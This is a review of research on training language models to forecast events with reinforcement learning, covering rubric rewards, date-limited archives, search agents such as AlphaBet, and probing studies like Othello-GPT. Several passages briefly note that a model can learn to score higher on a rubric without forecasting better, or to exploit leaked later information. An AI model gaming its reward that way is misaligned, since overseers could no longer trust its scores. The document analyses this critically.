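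In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model far smaller than the frontier models they compared it with. The model researches a question in stages and writes up its current beliefs after each one. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades every stage on 15 criteria that cover searching, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping, and is never given the outcome. Each stage scores between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model invents a fact or commits another serious violation.

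The table gives Brier scores. Polymarket-Sim is the group's own set of 126 Polymarket questions, and the ForecastBench score covers 229 questions.

| Model | Polymarket-Sim | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B before training | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| After learning to research in stages, from examples | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric rewards, with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| After rubric rewards, with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
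| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

PPO is an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate how well the model should do. On Polymarket-Sim, most of the gain came before the rubric rewards, which improved the score by at most 0.015, or about one and a half standard errors by the rule in the section on Lightning Rod Labs. On ForecastBench, PPO gained 0.041, which is unlikely to be luck. GRPO gained less than half as much with the same rewards, so the result depends heavily on the algorithm.

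Chai and colleagues justify the method with a smaller study of 150 research attempts on 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors, such as overstated evidence, were correct about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes alone are not enough to detect bad reasoning. The result could also mean that the errors they counted do little harm to forecasts, so penalising them would not help much. Thirty questions are too few to decide between these explanations, although the gain on ForecastBench supports the researchers' explanation.

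They also prove that grading each stage gives the same training signal on average as waiting for the outcome, with less noise. The proof assumes that a stage's grade equals, on average, the final reward expected from that point. A grader that gives higher scores to thorough-looking work would break that assumption. *FutureWorld* raises the same objection to UniPat AI's approach, that a model can learn to score higher on the rubric without getting better at forecasting.

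### How many questions a model can learn from

Turtel and colleagues describe the passing of time as "free supervision", because outcomes label the forecasts and nobody has to write the answers. This is practical only for questions that resolve soon enough to wait for. At 500 one-day questions a day, FutureWorld could ask 182,500 questions in a year, and about 117,000 would remain if it kept discarding 36%.

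A developer who doesn't want to wait can use questions from the recent past, as Mantic and the others did. The questions then have to fit between the model's knowledge cutoff and today. If the cutoff was eight months ago, that window is about 243 days long, and a question that takes h days to resolve can open on any of the first 243 − h of them. With 500 new questions a day at every length, the supply looks like this:

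| Time to resolve | Days on which a question can open | Questions | Full periods of that length in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 242 | 121,000 | 243 |
| 30 days | 213 | 106,500 | 8 |
| 90 days | 153 | 76,500 | 2 |
| 180 days | 63 | 31,500 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A question that opened a year ago and resolved yesterday does not avoid this problem. The model has read the news from the first four months, so it faces an eight-month question with some extra background.

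The last column matters as much as the number of questions. The 76,500 questions that take 90 days all draw on the same two or three quarters. If interest rates fell during that time, the fall affected thousands of answers, and a model can earn rewards on all of them by learning that one fact. Lee and colleagues make the same point about economic indicators. A model trained on data from a boom may do badly in a recession.

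Developers also can't build up a supply of questions over the years, because each new base model may recall how the old ones turned out. If it recalls that an event happened, a rollout that forecasts 99% gets a reward of −0.0001, while one that reasons from the evidence to 70% gets −0.09, so training reinforces the recall.

Training on live questions about distant events avoids the problem of the knowledge cutoff, but the rewards arrive late. A forecast made today about October 2027 gets its reward in a year, when the model that made it may be two generations out of date and no longer worth updating.

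All of this favours short horizons, and short questions mostly reward finding the latest facts. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature in Dallas is largely a matter of looking up the weather forecast, and tomorrow's market leader is nearly always today's. The success of a two-year plan depends on how rivals respond and on small effects that build up, and this kind of training gives almost no reward for anticipating those things. Skill at short questions might still carry over to long ones, but in the simulated games of Merrill and colleagues, more capable models did better on the nearest dates and worse on the furthest. Checking this with real events would require waiting for the long questions to resolve.

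### What the 2025 position paper proposed

Lee and colleagues anticipated much of this in July 2025, when they called for large-scale training. They wanted to raise the number of training questions from about 10,000 to more than 100,000 by combining three sources:

- prediction markets;
- public databases, such as FRED, which covers mainly the US economy, and DBnomics, which reports holding a billion time series from around the world;
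- questions written automatically from news, Wikipedia and research papers.

Automatic question writing has advanced the furthest. The OpenForecaster group filtered more than 50,000 questions out of news articles, and FutureWorld already discards three quarters of its daily candidates. Automatic writing increases the number of questions but not their time horizon, because nobody can learn from an article published last month how a question asked this month will turn out in 2030.

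Three of the paper's other proposals try to get round the time limit itself.

A forecast about 2030 can be scored against the market price three months from now instead of the final outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a test in the next three months has a 25% chance of success. Success would raise the event's chance to 90%, and failure would lower it to 10%. The later price averages 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, so a model scored by squared error against it still does best by saying 30%. The later price is also less noisy, with a variance of 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, compared with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the final outcome. The method works only if the later price is right on average, which may not hold for distant events because few people trade on them. Where there is no market, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast, but this depends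 even more on that forecast being good.

Training questions can come from past events that a model recalls poorly. For example, it may recall two research papers but not which one's method did better on a benchmark. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained an open model on 7,000 such pairs. The trained model picked the winner 77% of the time on 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff, while agents without special training did no better than chance. Any pair of similar products or companies could supply questions like these, going back decades. Lee and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such training would improve forecasting in general.

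A language model would write news articles about invented outcomes, such as a rocket launch failing when it had succeeded. The model being trained could not earn the reward by remembering the real launch, so it would have to read the articles. The method would have the invented story depart from real events at a date when the outcome was still uncertain, so that the false outcomes would not distort how often such events happen in the training data. The articles would still reflect only the writing model's assumptions about why launches fail, so the trained model might learn that model's storytelling habits.

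About fifteen months later, developers have taken up the proposals unevenly:

| Proposal | What developers have done |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 questions | Turtel and colleagues reached 110,000, most of them machine-written |
| Public databases | A small study of trade disruption; some of FutureWorld's daily questions |
| Questions from the news | The OpenForecaster group, at half the proposed scale |
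| Later market prices | A forum author trained on market prices, then switched to outcomes |
| Grading the reasoning | UniPat AI, and Chai and colleagues |
| Invented outcomes | None of the systems described so far |

The forum post in the table is *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, from the discussion site LessWrong. Its author found training on Polymarket prices more stable because prices are less random than outcomes, but disliked their limits and biases. The author then built a training environment where the model can use news, financial data and search trends only up to a chosen date, and reports that DeepSeek V3.1 trained this way easily beat much larger closed models. That test had only 100 questions, barely enough by the earlier arithmetic to detect a consistent difference of 18 percentage points between two forecasters.

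No published run has yet combined the largest set of questions with the largest models. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on their 110,000 questions, while Mantic trained a model more than eight times that size on about 10,000.

### Models that stop in the past

A developer who wants to use questions about events years ahead now could train a model from scratch on old text only. If the text ended in 2013, the model could be asked to forecast events ten years later, and the answers would already be known.

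Such models exist, at a small scale. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. The researchers tested how well each model predicts text from different years and found a clear break at its cutoff, as there should be if no later text had slipped in. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built similar models that can follow instructions in a chat. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of dated web text. They approach Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, two open models without a date limit, in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose training text stops just before the First World War, as well as Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs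 between 1913 and 1946.

The projects with recent cutoffs are mainly meant to provide clean tests of economic forecasts. Researchers could also use the models for outcome-based reinforcement learning, but they would face several obstacles.

- **Weak models.** LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023, and models at that level lack much of the reasoning that later training gave to current ones. A frontier developer would have to pay for a separate training run on a smaller body of text, and get a worse model out of it.
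- **Leaks in other places.** A page from 2012 may carry an edit from 2019. Examples that teach a model to follow instructions can also give away later facts, especially if a modern model wrote them, so the DatedGPT group put together a separate set for each cutoff year. The news archive that the model searches needs the same care.
- **Very few decades.** Every ten-year question that opens in January 2014 is about the same ten years. A model that has trained on half of them knows about the pandemic, which helps it with the other half. A fair test would train a model with a 2004 cutoff on questions that resolve by 2014, and then test it on questions from 2014 to 2024. With annual cutoffs that begin in 2000, as some families of models have, there is room for only one such split.

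The historical models offer more decades, but their text comes from scanned pages and contains many transcription errors, and the politics and economics of the 1920s differ from today's. Date-limited models therefore remove the wait for answers to long-range questions, but they supply few independent examples of what can happen over ten years.

### Simulated worlds

Simulations can supply as many long histories as a developer's budget allows. In the strategy game that Merrill and colleagues used, a program can play the game to the end and immediately provide the answer to a question about turn 180. The developer can rerun the same situation a thousand times to estimate the probability of an outcome, which would remove most of the noise that makes real outcomes a poor training signal. The developer can also change one decision and see what follows, which no archive of real events allows.

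The answers to simulated questions, however, follow the simulator's rules. A model that learns when an empire in the game runs out of money has learned about the game's economy, which works differently from a real government's budget. A simulated epidemic has the same problem, because its designers decide in advance how people respond to the disease. Long-horizon simulated questions would help a model with long-horizon real ones only to the extent that it learns something general, such as how to allow for an opponent's reaction or how fast uncertainty should grow with time.

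## AlphaBet and other agents that learn to search before they forecast

In most of the training runs so far, the model read only what its developers gave it, so the reward could not teach it to look for evidence. In 2026, several groups made searching part of training. *FutureWorld*, which appeared in April, rewarded a model's search queries, but its tests measured only the final forecasts. The tests of AlphaBet, which appeared in October, also measured how much of the gain came from better searching.

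### The ceiling on fixed evidence

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an earlier Oxford thesis, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on the 512 Polymarket markets with the most trading. A commercial model with internet access wrote a few paragraphs of background for each question. The reward measured how close the forecast came to the market price, not the outcome. It was the negative cross-entropy, which averages the logarithms of the model's probabilities for Yes and No, weighted by the market's probabilities, so higher is better.

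| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

All three sizes overtook the much larger Claude model and then stopped improving at about the same level. Levy concluded that the summaries were limiting their performance, since a bigger model could not get more from the same few paragraphs. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

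The table is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. Levy ran each size only twice, and the best and worst runs were both of the 7-billion-parameter model. The score also cannot reach zero, since even a model that copied the market price exactly would score −0.33 on a question priced at 10% or 90%. These models may therefore have stopped improving partly because they had little left to gain.

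Levy rewarded closeness to prices because of an experiment with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model learned from the true answers. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a probability and flipped a weighted coin, so a true answer of 70 became 100 with 70% probability and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the copy trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time, and the copy trained on coin flips about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for using the right format, was right about 67.5% of the time, so on average training on coin flips was worse than training with no information about the answers.

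Levy also let models read Wikipedia pages as they stood on the forecast date and rewarded them for real outcomes. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed the randomness of outcomes, but wrote in an October 2026 note that these experiments had divided rewards by the standard deviation, the flaw that Bereket and Leskovec identified. That flaw weakens the results, so the failure is little evidence about whether a model can learn to search.

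### A searchable past

Training a model to search for evidence on past events requires an archive that stops at the forecast date, because an ordinary search engine would return the outcome. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built one from 18.8 million news articles published between March 2025 and May 2026. The agent has three tools:

- **Search** returns the articles closest in meaning to a query, with dates and short extracts, and ignores anything later than the forecast date.
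- **Read** opens an article that the agent has already found.
- **Compute** runs Python code, for example to work out a base rate or simulate the rest of a season.

Each article's date comes from the publisher's metadata or from the day a crawler collected it. If that date is too early, the article can still leak the outcome.

The questions come from Polymarket events that lasted more than a week and had steady trading. Each event appears at between three and ten dates. Within those limits, the number of dates is the square root of the number of usable days, so an event with 25 usable days gets five. The researchers divided each event's life into that many periods and picked one date from each, favouring days when the price moved sharply or a lot of news came out.

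Liqin Ye of Georgia Tech and colleagues used this archive to train AlphaBet. Ye led both projects. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it on 3,965 tasks made from 1,028 events, with several forecast dates per event. The forecast dates ran from August 2025 to February 2026. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, so it could not have memorised the outcomes before this training.

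For each task, the model makes 16 attempts, each with up to 200 tool calls. The reward is the negative Brier score, minus penalties for badly formatted answers or calls to nonexistent tools. GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, then trains the model on everything it wrote, including its search queries.

One outcome can be used to score forecasts of an event made on different dates. Suppose a treaty has a 30% chance of being signed given the evidence available in early February, and an 80% chance given the evidence available by late March. Both forecasts are scored against the same outcome, but under a proper scoring rule the forecasts with the best expected score are still 30% in February and 80% in March. These tasks aren't independent, though. If the treaty collapses at the last minute, that one surprise penalises a sensible forecast at every date.

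### The information gap and the reporting gap

An agent that searches can go wrong in two ways. The information gap is the loss from failing to find evidence that was in the archive. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that the evidence it found does not support.

Suppose the archive contains one decisive article about a yes-or-no question. Given what the article reports, the event is 90% likely half the time and 30% likely the other half. For an agent that misses the article, the best forecast is 60%, the average of the two. Suppose the agent is overconfident and forecasts 75%.

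| Source of error | Calculation | Cost in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, which no forecaster can remove | average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.1500 |
| Information gap | (0.9 − 0.6)², and the same for 0.3 | 0.0900 |
| Reporting gap | (0.75 − 0.6)² | 0.0225 |
| Total | | 0.2625 |

Training on fixed evidence can shrink only the reporting gap, because the model cannot find missing articles. That would explain Levy's ceiling, and it limits what Mantic's run on prepared summaries could achieve. Ye and colleagues prove that the two gaps add up in this way for every strictly proper score, as long as no outcome leaks. Maximising the reward therefore minimises their sum, but it need not shrink both, since a model could search worse than before and still get a higher reward by reporting better probabilities.

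### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers tested AlphaBet on 230 Forecast-Dojo events and 343 FutureX questions, all from March to May 2026. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the usual score on a yes-or-no question. The Polymarket row comes from the Forecast-Dojo study.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier |
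|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air trained by OpenForecaster's method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |
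| Polymarket price | 64.5% | 0.498 | | |

The gain on Forecast-Dojo is unlikely to be luck, because the 95% intervals don't overlap. The interval is 0.685 to 0.777 for the original model and 0.574 to 0.677 for AlphaBet. On FutureX the intervals overlap slightly. Before training, GLM-4.5-Air's probabilities were barely better than an even split, and training closed about 45% of the gap to the market price.

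Forecast-Dojo removed events where the market already gave the eventual outcome a probability close to 100%, but its rule as described keeps events where the market gave a similar probability to an outcome that didn't happen. This makes market prices look less reliable in the comparison than they would on an unfiltered set, and a model trained on these events may learn to distrust favourites too much.

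AlphaBet ties with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but is well behind the best general models. In the Forecast-Dojo study, Ye and colleagues gave the same kind of tools to 12 models that they had not trained to forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol got a Brier score of 0.554 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 0.589, though these scores are not exactly comparable with AlphaBet's because the study treats unusable answers more leniently. Tools improved the scores of all 12 models, and GPT-5.5's improvement, from 0.698 to 0.564, was larger than AlphaBet's gain from training.

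The OpenForecaster row shows how a model trained on fixed passages did when it had to search for itself. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo got worse. The scoring puts it at a disadvantage because it gives only one answer and a confidence. The researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the other answers, about seven on average. That does not explain why its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, compared with 8.9 for AlphaBet.

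### Swapping the readers

To separate better searching from better reporting, Ye and colleagues saved the articles and search results that the untrained model and AlphaBet each collected for every task. They then gave each collection to four models that could read but not search. The table gives Brier scores.

| Reader | No articles | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
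| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader did better with AlphaBet's articles than with the untrained model's, by 0.011 to 0.016, so AlphaBet had learned to find evidence that also helps models from other companies. The gain is statistically significant for each reader but small compared with the 0.10 to 0.12 that the untrained model's searches already added. The comparison did not control for the amount of evidence, so AlphaBet's collections may be better partly because they are larger.

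Given the same articles, AlphaBet scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the model it started from. Reporting therefore improved about four times as much as searching. On a yes-or-no question, the reporting gain is equivalent to removing a consistent error of about 17 percentage points, and the searching gain to removing one of about 8 points.

Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for an even split, so it was overconfident. AlphaBet scored 0.765 without articles. This improvement of 0.035 is more than half of the reporting gain, so most of that gain may not depend on having articles to read. It could come from learning to be less confident. AlphaBet may also have picked up facts from the news it read in training, which runs until February 2026, just before the test events.

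The two gains together come to 0.074, but AlphaBet beat the original model by 0.105 when each did its own research. The other 0.031 may have come from AlphaBet giving fewer unusable answers. An unusable answer gets the worst possible score, 2, in the main test, but counts as an even split in the reader test. If about one in 40 of the original model's answers were unusable, that would explain the difference.

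### Several dates per event

Training on several dates instead of one lowered the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.668 to 0.626. The benefit grew with distance from the end of the event:

| Time left until the event closed | Gain from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |

This is encouraging for longer forecasts, though these were still only weeks ahead. Half of the test forecasts were for events that closed within six days.

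The comparison does not show that revisiting an event helps. Both versions trained on the same 1,028 events with the same number of attempts at each step, so the single-date version repeated each task about four times as often. Turtel and colleagues found that a second pass over their questions caused severe overfitting, and repetition could have hurt the single-date version in the same way. A fairer control would use 3,965 different events with one date each.

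The researchers also tried a version that kept a notebook. At each date it wrote down its current view, the evidence and the open questions, and it reread them at the next date. It scored 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo, slightly worse than the version that started afresh. The researchers suggest this is because each forecast is rewarded separately, so the agent gets no reward for writing a note that improves next week's forecast. This matters for the worry about planning, because the notebook was the only part of the system where an action could help later, and the training did not reward such actions.

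Notebooks had similar effects on untrained models in the Forecast-Dojo study. They cut the cost of research by a median of 24% for the five commercial models, but improved forecasts for only six of the 12 models overall.

### Do Your Own Research

The second system from October 2026 uses a smaller model and messier evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B to forecast 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions from dates 7 to 90 days before they resolved. They kept only questions that the market priced between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. The model can search the web three times, read pages and look up financial data, but it cannot see the market price.

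Live web pages contain news from after the forecast date, so the system filters its search results in three ways. It blocks prediction-market sites, removes results and lines with later dates, and has Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, judge whether each remaining result reveals the answer.

After training, the model scored 0.254 on 265 later questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. These are "soft-Brier" scores, which use the usual scale from 0 to 1 and count any question a model declines to answer as 0.25. Afifi and colleagues say their model beat every frontier model they tested, at about 5% of the cost.

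The lead over Claude could easily be noise. By the arithmetic in the section on Lightning Rod Labs, if the two models' forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average gap between their scores over 265 questions has a standard error of about 0.012, six times the reported lead of 0.002. Confirming that lead at two standard errors would take about 40,000 questions, or 10,000 if the forecasts typically differed by only 10 points.

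One of the sample questions, on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, illustrates the same point. He did not have one. Claude's forecast was 35%, for a score of 0.12, and the trained model's was 20%, for 0.04. Six or seven questions like that would produce the whole lead. The leads over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models, at 0.019 to 0.032, are more likely to be real.

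A bigger problem with calling this a win is that answering 50% to every question scores 0.250, which beats the trained model and all four commercial models. Declining to answer any question would also beat them. The crowd scored 0.189. On the 104 questions that the market priced between 30% and 70%, the trained model beat Claude by 0.007 but scored 0.274, even further behind a constant 50%. The result is a tie among models that all forecast badly without the market price. When Afifi and colleagues showed the models the price, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, an improvement several times larger than any from training.

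### Fewer searches

The trained model attempted 2.25 searches per rollout, down from 3.8 before training. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, because the model learned to stop repeating failed searches and reason from what it had. But the system allows only three searches, so before training an average of at least 0.8 attempts per rollout went over the limit. Some of the drop therefore comes from learning to stay within the limit, which is useful but closer to learning the rules of the environment than learning how to do research.

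The published record of the Iran question shows how uneven the learned skill is. The forecast date was 11 June 2026, yet the model's second search was about Trump's 2024 campaign and its third also included "2024". That last search happened to return an article from April 2026 about negotiations then under way. The model raised its estimate from 8% to 75%, then noticed that the question required Trump to attend in person and cut it to 20%. It read the rules well and searched badly. (In this run, from another variant of the experiment, the model could have looked up the market price but did not.)

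Training also improved calibration, lowering the expected calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. In a variant where the model could not search, the error fell from 0.170 to 0.103, a slightly larger improvement. This matches the reader-swap test, in which most of AlphaBet's gain came from how it stated probabilities. The share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%, because the training reward was lower for not answering than for a guess of 50%.

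### Levy's date-limited web

Levy, the forum author whose DeepSeek experiment came up in the last section, returned to the problem after the thesis. According to the blog version, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, the model can use dated news and financial data, search Wikipedia and open old copies of pages from the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. All of the results below are self-reported. Levy built the environment, chose the test questions and ran the comparisons.

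According to Levy, progress no longer stalled once the model could search. The 100 test questions came from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Levy found that a model trained with as few as three tool calls could make good use of ten in the test. This saved a lot of money, because the cost of training rises with the square of the length of an attempt.

Levy's most striking claim is that a few thousand dollars of this training improved forecasting more than two years of general progress, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test was small, and there are other reasons to doubt the claim:

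- All the models used tools that Levy had built for training. The trained model had practised with them, and the commercial models had not.
- If any later information slipped through the date limits, training would have rewarded the model for finding and using it. The untrained models had no such practice.

The last problem affects every study in which a model searches a reconstructed past, including AlphaBet. Live forecasting avoids it. Levy entered a trained model in Metaculus competitions in March 2026. The model won a few hundred dollars, which suggests the skill works with live tools but doesn't show that the skill outweighs two years of progress. Levy says the model still doesn't beat the best systems, which combine elaborate research programs with several models.

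Levy also reports that training on the prices of busy markets gave fast gains on that type of question but carried over poorly to others, though the post gives no figures for this comparison. Levy guesses that busy markets attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find and repeat other people's forecasts, which fails for questions that few people have written about. If so, this training can make a model better at searching without making it better at forecasting.

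AlphaBet could have learned something similar, although its reward depended on the outcome rather than the price. It trained on Polymarket events with steady trading, and newspapers quote polls, bookmakers and analysts when they cover that kind of event. An article that quotes the odds would have helped all four readers in the swap test.

### General research ability, or a forecasting habit?

None of these studies tested the trained models on research tasks other than forecasting. Ye and colleagues used Forecast-Dojo and FutureX, Afifi and colleagues used only Polymarket questions, and Levy used Polymarket prices and Metaculus questions. *FutureWorld* and Chai and colleagues, whose models also search for themselves, reported only forecasting results too. It is therefore unknown whether AlphaBet is better than GLM-4.5-Air at other research tasks, such as tracing the origin of a disputed claim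 or summarising what is known about a chemical.

There are reasons to expect some carry-over to other research. Choosing a good query, opening the right article and comparing sources are useful in most research, and AlphaBet's gain on FutureX shows that its skill was not limited to Polymarket's style of question. In the Forecast-Dojo study, Ye and colleagues also found that models that recorded more new evidence tended to improve their forecasts more over the life of an event (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 12 models). The correlation with the number of searches was only 0.31. This matters for carry-over because noticing which facts matter is closer to general research ability than searching a lot.

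The reasons for doubt are at least as strong. AlphaBet searched only an archive of English-language news, where the most useful article is often the latest one, while scientific or technical research depends on older papers, data and careful reading of methods. AlphaBet's instructions already included breaking up the question, rephrasing failed searches and checking facts in more than one article, so it may have learned to follow them more reliably without learning a new method.

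The reward is also a weak signal of which searches help. GRPO gives every query in an attempt the same credit, so a lucky forecast reinforces even the poor searches that came before it. Such errors average out over many events, but 1,028 is a small number, and the weak signal may be one reason searching improved less than reporting.

Chai and colleagues address this problem by grading the searches themselves. Their rubric scores whether each query targets information that could change the forecast and whether the model stops when more searching would add little. Those criteria would suit most research, so their model is more likely than AlphaBet to have become more capable in general. But some of the improvement in forecasting doesn't require training. Giving the untrained model a tool for condensing its notes as it worked improved its Brier score on their Polymarket questions from 0.221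 to 0.193.

A direct test would need little compute compared with AlphaBet's training, which ran for 62 hours on 136 high-end graphics processors. Researchers could give GLM-4.5-Air and AlphaBet the same archive and ask questions about past events that the articles fully answer. The reporting gap would then hardly matter, since the right answer would be near certain once the model found the evidence. If AlphaBet answered more questions correctly, it would have learned to search better in general, at least in news archives. Repeating the test with scientific papers would show whether the skill extends beyond news.

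## Orbits, board games and hidden states: does accurate prediction build a world model?

AlphaBet learned to find better evidence and state better probabilities, but a model could learn both without representing how one event leads to another. Researchers were asking before AlphaBet whether learning to predict also teaches a network how its world works. They have mostly studied this in worlds much simpler than politics, where they can check the true state at every step.

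### The claim and its rival

The claim is that long, accurate predictions are hard to make without modelling the process that produces the data. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies this to language. Text often describes events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can indirectly teach a model how actions lead to results.

The rival claim is that a network can predict well using shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data and fail elsewhere. Similarly, in astronomy, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same orbits but also applied to forces and motions that the ellipses did not cover.

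*What Should Embeddings Embed?* gives a theoretical reason why both claims can be right. It shows that the internal representations of networks trained on next-word prediction correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that keep everything useful for predicting what comes next. For flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are such a summary, because the order of the flips doesn't help predict the next one. By this account, a network learns as much about its world as the prediction task requires and need not learn more.

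### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour several times without that square appearing again in the list of moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to continue such lists. Each move was one of 60 symbols. The network started from random weights and was not told that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games.

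After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The version trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was only 0.02%.

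They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some fact from a network's internal activity, here whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rates at the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
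| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the edit had no effect. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to choose moves.

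The poor result for linear probes came from how the researchers had labelled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc switches label every turn, so a linear probe trained to detect "black" fails, but one trained to detect "mine" succeeds. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled boards.

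Othello is a favourable case, though, because the moves determine the board completely and each game supplies dozens of them to predict. The largest forecasting set described so far has about 110,000 questions, close to the number of championship games, and each question gives only one noisy outcome. The comparison is rough because forecasting training starts from a model that has already read a great deal of text, but it suggests that the outcomes alone could not teach much about how the world works.

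### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The table compares its mean squared error on new solar systems with that of two simple alternatives.

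| Forecast | One step ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The orbit's average position | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| The last known position | 0.00012 | 0.040 |
| The trained network | 0.00000002 | 0.00004 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the size of the force across thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions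 and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison is partly unfair to the network. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have worked out m₁ from the orbits, while the simple method was given it directly. Two further results suggest that the missing mass does not fully explain the failure. In the solar system test, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes the effect of mass, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths reveal the masses because both bodies visibly move. The formula it implied was also wrong, with the force falling off exponentially with distance.

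Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the remaining times. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the training data of all three. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models are much stronger.

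### Enough of the board to play

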